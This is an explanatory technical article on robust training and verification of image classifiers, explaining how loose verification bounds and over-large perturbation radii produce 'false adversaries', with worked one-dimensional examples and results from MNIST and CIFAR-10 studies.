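# False adversaries in robust training: loose verification bounds and over-large perturbation radii

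## How a correct answer gets counted as an adversarial error

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as a picture of a handwritten digit, computes a score for each possible class, and answers with the highest-scoring class. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed by a small amount so that a classifier that got the original right gets the changed version wrong. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, credit the term to Szegedy and colleagues, though people working on spam filters had encountered the problem earlier.

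Robust training tries to produce classifiers that withstand such alterations. It has to assume some limit on the attacker, who could otherwise replace a 3 with an 8. The radius, ε, is the largest input change that training or verification assumes an attacker can make, measured in a stated norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice, a radius of 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to 0.1 in either direction. The ball around an example is the set of all inputs within ε of it.

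"False adversary" is an umbrella term for anything counted as an adversarial error inside that ball even though the network gives no wrong answer there. Verification software often uses bounds on the network's output, and a loose bound may allow for a wrong answer that no input in the ball produces. The radius may also be so large that the ball includes inputs of another class, in which case a correct answer on those inputs counts as an error. The term is not standard, and papers refer instead to false positives, spurious counterexamples, label noise or over-regularisation.

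### The worst case, from below and from above

Let $z_j(x)$ be the network's score for class $j$ on input $x$, and let $y$ be the true class. In the notation of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, the margin against class $j$ is $m_j(x) = z_y(x) - z_j(x)$. The network classifies $x$ correctly when every margin is positive. It is robust on a ball when every margin stays positive at every input in the ball, so robustness depends on the worst-case margin, which is the smallest margin anywhere in the ball.

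Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make a loss $L$ small on average over the data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\, \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the allowed change δ that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training. The formula applies the label $y$ of $x$ to every $x+\delta$ without checking whether it is still correct. Mądry and colleagues chose the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity between images, so the assumption that the label stays correct depends entirely on the choice of radius.

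Training has to approximate the inner maximum because nobody can compute it exactly for a network of realistic size. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, whose neurons output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) note in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that an exact solver could take a few hours to process one data point on a network of 300 hidden neurons. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n of the smallest change, measured in the ℓ1 norm, that fools a network of n neurons.

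Attack-based training, usually called adversarial training, fits the network to the worst inputs that an attack finds in the ball. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the ball, steps in the direction that raises the loss, moves back into the ball whenever a step leaves it, and repeats. The point where it stops is a real input in the ball, so the loss there is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. How close that bound is to the true maximum has to be tested by experiment. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks might exist.

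Bound-based training, usually called certified training, minimises a loss computed from a bound on the worst case over the ball. The bound comes from an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce on the ball and usually some it can't. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes one by passing lower and upper limits for each neuron through the network, ignoring how neurons depend on one another. Linear relaxation keeps some of those dependencies by bounding each neuron with linear functions of earlier values. Much of the looseness in such relaxations comes from unstable neurons. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) defines these as neurons whose bounds don't determine whether they are on or off under the perturbation.

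Turning bounds on margins into a bound on the loss takes one more step. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, equals $\log\big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-m_j}\big)$. It can only rise when a margin falls, so putting a lower bound in place of each margin gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) gives the general condition: the loss must increase with the wrong-class scores and must not change when all scores shift together. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *MixTrain*, state the two approximations as a pair of inequalities, which join into one chain:

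$$L(\text{attack}) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; L(\text{bound})$$

The right-hand inequality holds only if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never certifies a network that fails. An over-approximation must therefore include every real output, though it may also include outputs that no input produces. A complete verifier also settles every case, given enough time, but Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that it leaves some cases unresolved under a time limit. The code for a verifier that is sound in theory may still be unsound. Experiments in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) exposed a bug, since fixed by the developers, that made a popular verifier issue false claims of robustness.

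Tjeng and colleagues measured all three error rates in the chain on one small network, trained with a bound-based method at a radius of 0.1 to classify MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The network misclassified 1.89% of unperturbed test images, so its standard accuracy (the share of test examples it classifies correctly) was 98.11%. PGD found errors for 4.11% of images, and the exact figure was 4.38%. The bound used in earlier work could not rule out an error for 5.82%. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at the stated radius, so the same network scores 94.18% with the loose bound and 95.62% with the exact method. The 1.44-point difference consists of false alarms. An incomplete verifier leaves the status of those images undetermined, but a certified error rate counts them as errors.

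### A single example at two radii

A one-dimensional example shows the difference between the two kinds of false adversary. Each input is a number, which belongs to class A if it is above 0 and class B if it is below 0. The training example is 0.2, so it belongs to class A. Suppose the network is perfect, with a margin for A over B of $m(x) = x$, which is positive exactly when A is the correct class.

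With a radius of 0.1, the ball runs from 0.1 to 0.3. Every input in it is class A and the worst-case margin is 0.1, so there is no error to find. But suppose the network computes 3x in one neuron and 2x in another, then subtracts to get the margin. A verifier that bounds the two neurons separately gets a range of 0.3 to 0.9 for 3x and 0.2 to 0.6 for 2x. It then combines the lowest 3x with the highest 2x to get a margin of 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, which would mean class B. No input gives that margin, since 3x is 0.3 only at x = 0.1 and 2x is 0.6 only at x = 0.3. A wrong-class output that a loose bound allows but no input in the ball produces is called a spurious violation. The difference between the true worst-case margin and the bound is the slack, here 0.4. The true worst-case cross-entropy loss is about 0.64, but the bound gives 0.85, so bound-based training uses a loss that no input in the ball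 produces. An attack cannot produce a spurious violation, because it has to find an actual input.

With a radius of 0.3 the ball runs from −0.1 to 0.5, and everything in it below 0 is a B. The network answers B there, correctly, while the training objective demands A. These inputs are label-changing points: their true class differs from that of the example at the centre. PGD walks straight to them, since that is where the loss is highest. A better verifier does not help either. A complete one, with no slack at all, would still report a violation at −0.05, because the network's answer there really does differ from the label at the centre. (A loose one piles its slack on top. Bounding the two neurons separately now gives −1.3 where the true worst-case margin is −0.1.)

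To satisfy the objective at this example, the network must move its boundary from 0 to below −0.1, which misclassifies genuine Bs. If the data also contain a B at −0.2, the ball around it reaches up to 0.1. The two balls then overlap from −0.1 to 0.1, and no classifier can satisfy the objective at both examples.

So a tighter bound removes spurious violations but not label-changing points, which only a smaller radius can remove. A smaller radius also helps with spurious violations, because the slack in this example is four times the radius.

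Gourdeau and colleagues give the formal version of the problem at 0.3. For a classifier $h$ and the true labelling $c$, they compare two definitions of robust risk, both of them probabilities over a randomly drawn example $x$:

- "exact in the ball": some $z$ in the ball has $h(z) \ne c(z)$, so the classifier is wrong about $z$ itself;
- "constant in the ball": some $z$ in the ball has $h(z) \ne c(x)$, so the classifier departs from the label at the centre.

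A perfect classifier always has zero exact-in-the-ball risk, but its constant-in-the-ball risk can be positive. For parity functions, the label depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping one of those bits changes the true class, so at a radius of one bit the perfect classifier has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1, the maximum. Conversely, a network that has moved its boundary below −0.1 has no constant-in-the-ball error at the example at 0.2, yet it misclassifies real inputs in that ball. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) considers the extreme case where the ball covers the whole input space. Constant-in-the-ball risk is then lowest for a classifier that gives every input the same label, while exact-in-the-ball risk is still lowest for the true labelling.

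The min-max objective is a constant-in-the-ball objective for a practical reason. Evaluating it requires only the label of $x$, whereas evaluating the exact version requires the true class of points that nobody has labelled. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact version. That seems right for theory, where one can posit an oracle that supplies the missing labels, but no such oracle is available when training on images.

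An image's true class is the one people see in it. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) distinguishes perturbation-based adversarial examples, which keep the true label but change the model's prediction, from invariance-based ones, which change the true label but leave the prediction unchanged. On an invariance-based example inside the ball, the network has learned to keep its prediction constant, as the training objective requires, even though the true label has changed. Jacobsen found such images within the norm bound and showed that classifiers trained for norm-bounded robustness were more vulnerable to them than undefended classifiers.

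### Three radii that a network has, and one that somebody chooses

It is easy to confuse loose bounds with large radii, because both look like overestimates of the danger. A sound verifier does overestimate the set of reachable outputs, but the effect on the radius is the reverse. In the example above, the lower limit on the margin at radius r is 3(0.2 − r) − 2(0.2 + r), or 0.2 − 5r, which stays positive only while r is below 0.04. The network in fact keeps its answer up to 0.2. The verifier's certified radius is 0.04 and the true radius is 0.2, so overestimating the outputs has made the safe radius look five times too small. An attack errs on the other side. If it steps over the nearest error and first hits one at 0.21, then 0.21 is the figure it returns. For any sound verifier and any attack:

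certified radius ≤ true radius ≤ distance to the nearest error the attack finds

Both outer figures come from a search over radii. The procedure in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) runs PGD at a trial radius, then halves the radius if PGD succeeds or doubles it if PGD fails, repeating until the changes become negligible. To find the certified radius, it runs a verifier instead, doubling the radius after a proof and halving it when there is none.

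Weng and colleagues measured the ordering on MNIST networks, using their own linear relaxation, Fast-Lin, to compute the certified radius and the exact solver Reluplex to compute the true one. The figures are ℓ∞ distances averaged over 100 test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target.

| Network | Certified radius | True radius | Nearest error found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
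| 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| 3 layers of 20 neurons | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0308 | not feasible | 0.1291 |
| 3 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0222 | not feasible | 0.1484 |

On the small networks, the attack estimates the true radius much more closely than the certificate does. The attack overestimates it by about 4% with two layers and 19% with three, while the certified radius is only 40% and 34% of the true one. On the large networks the exact radius is unknown. It lies somewhere between the certified radius and the attack's estimate, which is more than four times as large with two layers and nearly seven times with three. Tjeng and colleagues, using an exact solver on small MNIST networks, likewise found that the best certified ℓ∞ radius was less than half the true one. They connect this with an earlier observation that incomplete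 verifiers do badly on networks not optimised for them, so the gap should not be taken as typical of networks produced by bound-based training.

All of these radii describe a finished network, whereas the ε in the training objective is chosen before training starts, and the verifier doesn't affect that choice. If ε is 0.3 but the other class begins at a distance of 0.2, even a perfect classifier cannot meet the objective. A tighter verifier does not fix this error, because loose bounds do not cause it.

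### One mistake under several names

Papers use conflicting terms for spurious violations. Wang and colleagues treat a reported violation as the positive result, and write that robust test inputs may fail to verify because of "false positives generated by over-approximation". Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, a paper on running several verifiers in sequence, treat a verdict of "robust" as the positive result, so they count the same robust but uncertified input as a false negative. They add that a sound bound produces no false positives in this sense.

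*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same convention and tests whether the false-positive category is empty. Its benchmark includes cases with planted counterexamples, so any claim of robustness on one of them is a false positive and indicates a soundness error in the verifier. "False positive" can therefore mean either that a verifier failed to prove a true property or that it claimed to prove a false one, which is far worse for a safety case. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by calling the report a "false alarm" and the counterexample that comes with it "spurious".

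The papers also define "margin" differently. Maleki and Adibi define it as the wrong-class score minus the true-class score, so a certificate requires a negative margin. De Bartolomeis and colleagues use the word for the smallest distance between two data points of different classes, which does not depend on any network.

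## Setting the radius: when does the ball reach another class?

Several measurements can show that a proposed radius is too large for a dataset before anyone trains a network with it, though none gives the right radius. The easiest uses only the labelled examples. In the one-dimensional case above, the examples at 0.2 and −0.2 could not both be classified robustly at a radius of 0.3 because their balls overlapped. Two balls of radius ε overlap whenever their centres are 2ε apart or closer, so that pair conflicts at any radius from 0.2 upwards. For a whole dataset, the test is whether ε is less than half the smallest distance between two examples of different classes.

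### Half the distance between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, ran this test on four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from some of the ImageNet classes). They call data r-separated if examples from different classes are always at least 2r apart. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. All distances are in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

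| Dataset | Radius in their experiments | Smallest distance, training to training | Half of that | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

All four radii pass. On MNIST, a radius of 0.3, which Mądry and colleagues used, also passes, but 0.4 fails. At 0.4, two balls around training images of different classes overlap, so the unlabelled points they share are assigned to both classes. No ball contains a training image of another class, since the nearest is 0.737 away.

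A dataset fails the test if even one pair of examples conflicts, so a failure may involve very few pairs. The average MNIST training image is 0.990 from its nearest neighbour of another class. Since pixels can't differ by more than 1, this average means that at most about 5% of the images can be within 0.8 of another class. A network can therefore still score well at a radius of 0.4.

The result depends on the single closest pair of images from different classes, so one wrong label can invalidate it. SVHN contains the same image twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, so the smallest distance between classes is zero and every radius is too large. Yang and colleagues removed that image and two others, out of 73,257, and then measured a smallest distance of 0.094. They also removed three duplicated images with conflicting labels and two noisy images from Restricted ImageNet. When they assigned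 labels at random, the smallest MNIST distance fell from 0.737 to 0.231, which indicates that with the real labels, images that lie close together tend to share a class.

Yang and colleagues prove that if a radius r passes the test, a single classifier can in principle be accurate and robust at that radius on every example. Their classifier gives each class a score equal to the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and picks the class with the lowest score. At an example of class y, the score for y is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Moving the input by up to r changes each distance by at most r, and therefore each score by at most 1. The score for y is then at most 1 and the others are at least 1, so the classifier still picks y throughout the ball, except for a possible tie at the edge.

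Real networks can represent something similar. Yang and colleagues trained networks on the test images, so the results don't measure generalization, but they do show that such networks exist. The networks reached at least 99.99% standard accuracy and 99.90% accuracy under attack on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, at the radii in the table.

None of this shows that the labels are right inside the balls. Yang and colleagues point out that they measured samples, while their theorem covers everything the data distribution can produce. The distribution may also leave out inputs that people could easily label. In the one-dimensional example, with A above 0 and B below, if the training examples are at 0.2 and −0.6, half the distance between them is 0.4, so a radius of 0.3 passes. The nearest-class rule puts its boundary at −0.2 and is perfectly robust on both examples, but it wrongly labels −0.05 as A.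 The radius passes because the data contain nothing near −0.05, even though the ball around 0.2 includes genuine Bs.

On MNIST the ℓ∞ norm makes the gap between classes look especially wide. Most pixels are close to pure black or pure white, so two images are almost 1 apart if a single pixel has ink in one and none in the other. A large distance between a 4 and a 9 is therefore weak evidence of how far a 4 must change before people read it as a 9. Jacobsen gives the extreme example of a classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. Rounding removes most changes smaller than 0.5, so the classifier is very robust by the usual measure. But two images that people read as a 1 and a 4 can round to the same image, and the classifier then has to give both the same answer.

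### Where people see a different digit

The threshold that matters is the distance at which the correct label changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define it for a single input x with label y as

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the label that people would give, and $\bot$ stands for images they can't label. Becoming illegible doesn't count as a change of label. Once ε reaches ε*(x), the ball around x contains a point that people would put in another class.

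Computing ε*(x) exactly would require a human label for every point near x. Finding one altered image that people read differently is much easier, and it proves that ε*(x) is no larger than the alteration. Tramèr and colleagues did this for 100 random MNIST test images. For each one, a program took training images of a chosen target digit, different from the original, and applied small rotations, shifts, shears and rescalings, which should not change the digit. It picked the transformed image nearest to the original, then moved each of the original's pixels towards it by up to 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, in a pixel editor that enforced the same limits.

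Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. Under the stated rule, a label had changed if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new one. The raters were unanimous on 98 out of 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

| Share of images whose label changed | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered by the program | 21% | 37% |
| Altered by hand | 26% | 88% |

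The 21% is probably too high under the 70% rule. In the earlier version of the study, which covered only the radius 0.3, Jacobsen reports the same 21% in a table, but in the text, raters agreed on a new label for 14 of 100 images and on the old one for 74, with 12 undecided. The table probably counts images where the most popular label was new, even without 70% agreement. The results for another attack, which limits how many pixels may change, also suggest this. Tramèr and colleagues report 55 changed labels, 34 unchanged and 18 undecided, which adds up to 107 images. Jacobsen's text has 48 changed, which brings the total to 100.

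Whichever figure is right, it is a minimum, because a search can miss images that exist. The hand-made images at 0.4 show how many more a better search can find. So a radius of 0.3 on MNIST passes the half-distance test, but for at least one image in seven, the ball contains an image that people read as a different digit. At 0.4, this is true of most images.

Running the program's search over the training set before choosing ε would be a stricter test than comparing raw images, because the search also covers plausible digits that aren't in the dataset. However, the search took minutes per image, and it only makes sense where comparing images pixel by pixel is meaningful.

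The study also shows that a correct certificate at such a radius can prove that a network ignores changes that turn one digit into another. Zhang and colleagues (2019) had used a bound-based method to train a network with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on the 100 images that the program had altered by up to 0.4. The network kept the original label on 96% of them, as one would expect from the certificate, but agreed with the human raters on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the hand-made images, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The 63% and 12% are the shares of images to which people still gave the original label.

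On the program's images at radius 0.4 that people had relabelled, an undefended network gave the new label 51% of the time, while a network trained against attacks at radius 0.3 gave it 16% of the time.

A network can do well at a radius that is too large, because training needn't run into contradictions even if many inputs in the balls have the wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues show this with a constructed two-class task. One feature, $x_1$, is either 1/2 or −1/2, and its sign determines the true class, so a change of more than 1/2 can always flip the class. Another, $x_2$, is either 1 or −1. It is almost unrelated to the class in the world at large, but in the tidied dataset that people collect, it matches the class with an error rate of at most α/2, for some small α. On this dataset, a classifier that uses only $x_2$ has an accuracy of at least 1 − α/2 even when an attacker may change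 every feature by 0.99, which is too little to flip the sign of $x_2$. Its robustness carries over to test data, because they have been tidied in the same way.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that MNIST has features that predict a digit's class within the dataset but not in general, and that survive large perturbations. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 1/2 is a fairly good guide to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and noise of 0.4 does not destroy that correlation, but it is presumably a poor guide for digits in general. The MNIST digits are also centred and straightened, so Tramèr and colleagues doubt that even an infinitely large dataset of this kind would contain their altered images. If so, neither collecting more data in the same way nor reaching high accuracy at a radius will reveal that the radius is too large.

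There is less evidence on photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved robustness at substantial radii. For CIFAR-10 they cite a 2018 study by Sharif and colleagues in which changes of up to 25/255, or 0.098, reliably fooled human labellers. This is just under the half-distance limit of 0.106, so here too a radius can pass the half-distance test and still be large enough to change what people see. Tramèr and colleagues also name two proposed defences that aimed for 32/255, or 0.125, which exceeds the limit. The common CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is well below all of these.

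A better choice of ε can't fully solve the problem, because a smaller change in pixel distance can matter more to a person than a larger one. In an ImageNet example from Jacobsen, removing a tennis ball from a picture takes an ℓ2 change of 23.2, while a nearly invisible alteration of the same picture measures 24.3. Any ℓ2 ball around the original picture that includes the harmless change also includes the one that removes the object. A better measure of distance would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because one labelled image per class would then be enough to classify everything by nearest neighbour.

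### An audit of counterexamples at small radii

The human studies looked for label-changing points on purpose. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, December 2025) gives evidence on how often they turn up in ordinary verification. It examines the counterexamples that αβ-CROWN, a leading verifier, finds when a network fails. These are actual inputs on which the network changes its answer, so loose bounds did not cause them. The paper calls a counterexample a false positive if an expert would accept the network's new answer for the altered image. An expert may accept several labels for one image, so a change from 0 to 6 on a scrawl that could be either counts as a false positive. The category is therefore somewhat wider than label-changing points.

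An ensemble of other classifiers stood in for the expert. For MNIST, it had nine members, and a label was acceptable if at least three chose it. For CIFAR-10, it had thirteen members, and the threshold was four. The MNIST counts below are totals over three networks trained without adversarial training.

| | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases (one image on one network) | 2,759 | 2,759 |
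| Proved robust | 1,214 | 358 |
| Timed out | 197 | 429 |
| Counterexample found | 1,348 | 1,972 |
| False positives among the counterexamples | 94 (7.0%) | 96 (4.9%) |

The number of false positives hardly changes as the radius grows, and their share falls only because ordinary errors increase faster. The larger ball contains everything in the smaller one, so the number of images with a label-changing point in reach cannot go down and may still have risen.

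The count also depends on which counterexample the verifier returns, because it stops after finding one per image. An undefended network makes mistakes in many directions, so the verifier will usually find a genuine error first, and an image with both a genuine error and a false positive nearby is counted as a true positive. In a second experiment, Afzal and colleagues had the verifier look only for points where the network's label was outside the set that the ensemble accepted for the original image. On the smallest network at a radius of 0.03, the number of genuine errors, as judged by people, rose from 616 to 660, while only 13 more images turned out to be robust. Most images with a false positive therefore also had a genuine error nearby.

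With the changed query, total false positives across the same three networks rise from 47 of 1,352 counterexamples (3.5%) at a radius of 0.03 to 77 of 2,022 (3.8%) at 0.05. This evidence is also weak, because Afzal and colleagues describe a human check only for the smallest network at 0.03, but it shows that the flat count is partly a result of the search.

Both radii are also very small for MNIST, at most a sixth of the 0.3 at which people began to change their labels in the earlier studies. A change of 0.05 per pixel is unlikely to turn a clear 3 into an 8. The false positives that Afzal and colleagues illustrate start from digits that were already ambiguous, and the number of such digits in a sample doesn't depend on the radius. That may be why the count stayed the same. These results don't show what would happen at 0.3.

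The ensemble's labels are also unreliable. Afzal and colleagues checked them by hand for the smallest MNIST network at 0.03. Of the 48 cases the ensemble labelled false positives, 13 were genuine errors, and of the 647 it labelled genuine errors, 44 were false positives. The corrected count is 79 false positives out of 695, or 11.4%. (The paper gives 12.86%, which doesn't fit its own figure of 88.63% for true positives.) The ensemble correctly identified only 35 of the 79. On one CIFAR-10 network at 0.03, it identified 8 of 35, and the corrected rate was 5.7%. Nobody made the same check at 0.05, so we don't know how the true rate changes between the two radii.

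The paper's headline rates before correction, 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, match only those two hand-checked runs. Pooling all the runs gives 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10.

### Radii for pairs of classes and for single inputs

A single radius has to suit the most easily confused classes as well as the most distinct ones. Jacobsen found that some pairs of digits were easier than others to turn into each other, and concluded that one radius for all the data may be hard to set. The radius could instead depend on which classes are involved.

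Wang, Eykholt and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Verifiable Training Using Pairwise Class Similarity*, do this for bound-based training. They first train an ordinary network and group its classes by how similar their weights are in the final layer. On CIFAR-10 this separates vehicles from animals. They then require robustness at a large radius $\varepsilon^O$ between groups and at a small radius $\varepsilon^I$ within each group, using a loss with two terms:

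$$L\big(-\underline{m}^{O}(x,\varepsilon^{O})\big) + L\big(-\underline{m}^{I}(x,\varepsilon^{I})\big)$$

The first term contains the lower bounds on the margins against classes in other groups, and the second contains the lower bounds for classes in the same group. The classifier must then score "dog" above "car" throughout a large ball around a picture of a dog, but above "cat" only throughout a smaller ball.

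They also tried a decision tree with a separate network at each branch. They trained the first network, which separates vehicles from animals, at the large radius, and the later ones, which make finer distinctions, at smaller radii. Where only two classes remained, such as cars and trucks, they required no robustness.

The CIFAR-10 results below compare both methods with training at a single radius. A verified error is the share of images for which the verifier could not rule out a mistake of the given kind.

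| Training | Error on unperturbed images | Verified error between groups, 8/255 | Verified error within groups, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radius, 2/255 | 44.25% | 58.92% | 43.42% |
| One radius, 8/255 | 57.10% | 24.60% | 46.60% |
| Two radii, single network | 48.13% | 25.43% | 44.75% |
| Two radii, decision tree | 36.79% | 20.28% | 40.26% |

The single network's standard accuracy is nine points higher than with training at 8/255 throughout, while its verified error between groups is less than one point higher. The tree does better on every measure, but it uses nine networks instead of one and provides no guarantee for some pairs of classes. Trees also scale badly with the number of classes. On CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes, a full tree that required robustness at every branch had an error of 86.67%, compared with 68.98% for a single network, because later branches can't correct a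 mistake made near the top.

These gains probably don't come from removing label-changing points. The distances measured by Yang and colleagues imply that the balls around CIFAR-10 training images don't overlap at 8/255. Wang and colleagues attribute the trouble to overlap between *estimated* regions, which the verifier's loose bounds enlarge. They group the classes by network weights, so the grouping doesn't show how far an image of a cat must change before people call it a dog. Using class-pair radii to avoid label-changing points would require measuring that distance for each pair, by comparing images or asking people.

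Some errors also do more harm than others. Wang and colleagues observe that a car that mistakes one speed limit sign for another drives a little too fast or too slow, while one that mistakes a speed limit sign for a stop sign halts in traffic. Strong guarantees matter more for the second kind of error, which usually involves classes that look less alike.

A finer approach measures the radius for each input separately instead of setting one in advance. Bosman, Berger and colleagues argue in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that people may not yet know enough to choose a radius in advance, and that accuracy at that radius doesn't show how much change each input tolerates. For example, two networks may both classify 90% of inputs robustly at a radius of 0.05, even though one would fail at 0.051 and the other would hold until 0.1. Bosman and colleagues therefore use a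 complete verifier to estimate each input's true radius, which they call its critical ε. The values for many inputs form a robustness distribution.

They find each value with a form of binary search that runs several verification queries at different radii in parallel. A proof at one radius makes every query at a smaller radius unnecessary, and a counterexample does the same for every larger one, so the search can cancel some of the other queries once the first answer arrives. This helps because verification times are unpredictable and some queries never finish.

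For 11 of 12 widely used MNIST networks, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Under such a distribution, most inputs tolerate modest changes and a few tolerate much larger ones. The critical values did not differ significantly between training and test images. After adversarial training, most of the distributions were no longer log-normal, though they generally moved towards larger values. For some networks on CIFAR-10 and on a traffic-sign dataset, complete verification required too much computation to give precise distributions.

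Such a distribution can offer hints but can't replace the tests on the data, because a network may change its answer well before or well after a person would. Bosman and colleagues found that an image with a small critical ε on one network generally had a small one on others, although there were exceptions and the link was weaker on test images. Some of the images with small values on several networks may be close to another class, which would make them good candidates for a human check or a smaller radius.

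If an image's critical ε is larger than ε*(x), the distance at which people change its label, the network keeps giving the original label after it has stopped being correct. The certified MNIST network has a critical ε of at least 0.4 on 87% of test images, and the hand-made alterations put ε*(x) at 0.4 or below for 88% of the 50 images tried. If those 50 images are representative, both conditions hold for at least 75% of the test set, and on each of those images the certificate guarantees a wrong answer somewhere in the ball.

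## Training on attacked inputs when the radius is too large

Attack-based training uses no verification bounds, so it can't produce spurious violations. Its only false adversaries are perturbed inputs whose true label has changed, and a larger radius can only add to them.

In each training step, PGD turns an example x with label y into an attacked input x′. The program then computes the loss at x′, still treating y as the correct answer, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce that loss.

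The formula for cross-entropy shows what happens when the label no longer fits. If $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives to class $j$ at x′, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score $z_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} p_j - 1 & \text{if } j = y \\ p_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training moves each score against its derivative, which raises the score of class y and lowers the others. Suppose the attack has turned an image labelled 3 into one that people read as an 8, and the network correctly gives 8 a probability of 0.95 and 3 a probability of 0.04. The derivative for 3 is then −0.96, so training strongly raises the score of the wrong answer. For an ordinary 3 that the network recognises with a probability of 0.96, the derivative is only −0.04. The label-changing image therefore counts for as much as 24 ordinary images in the derivative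 for this score, and it counts for more as the network gives the right answer a higher probability.

In the one-dimensional case, with a class A example at 0.2 and a class B example at −0.2, let the network's margin for A over B be wx, where w is a positive weight that training can change. With a radius of 0.1, the attack moves the two examples to 0.1 and −0.1. The loss at each is $\log(1 + e^{-0.1w})$, so training increases w and the network separates the classes more sharply. With a radius of 0.3, the attack moves them past each other, to −0.1 and 0.1, and the loss becomes $\log(1 + e^{0.1w})$. Training now reduces w until it reaches 0, where the network gives both classes the same score on every input. (A negative w does even worse.)

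### Multiplying the perturbation by 1, 2 and 3

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) included an early experiment that varied the size of the perturbation directly. The paper introduced an attack that searches for the smallest change to an image that alters a network's prediction. The attack treats the network as linear around the current point, takes the shortest step to the nearest class boundary of this linear approximation, and repeats until the prediction changes, usually within three steps. The paper measured a network's robustness as the average ratio of the change's ℓ2 norm to the image's ℓ2 norm.

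They then took four trained networks and trained three versions of each for five more epochs (passes through the training set). The first version used only images perturbed by DeepFool. The second used only images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step and needs much larger changes than DeepFool to fool a network. The third used unperturbed images. The table gives each version's error on unperturbed test images after this training.

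| Network | Unperturbed images | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Training on DeepFool's images made the MNIST networks 50% more robust and the Network in Network about 40% more. Training on the fast gradient images sometimes made networks less robust than before. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that those perturbations were too large. To test this, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 1, 2 and 3 and trained on the results. Their graph, for one network that the text doesn't name, shows robustness falling as the factor rose.

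The DeepFool paper explains the MNIST result by saying that oversized perturbations "can really change the class of the digits", and illustrates this with a 1 that turns into a 7. This is plausible, because DeepFool's perturbations for the MNIST LeNet averaged 20% of the image's norm, and tripling them gives 60%. But nobody counted how many digits had changed class.

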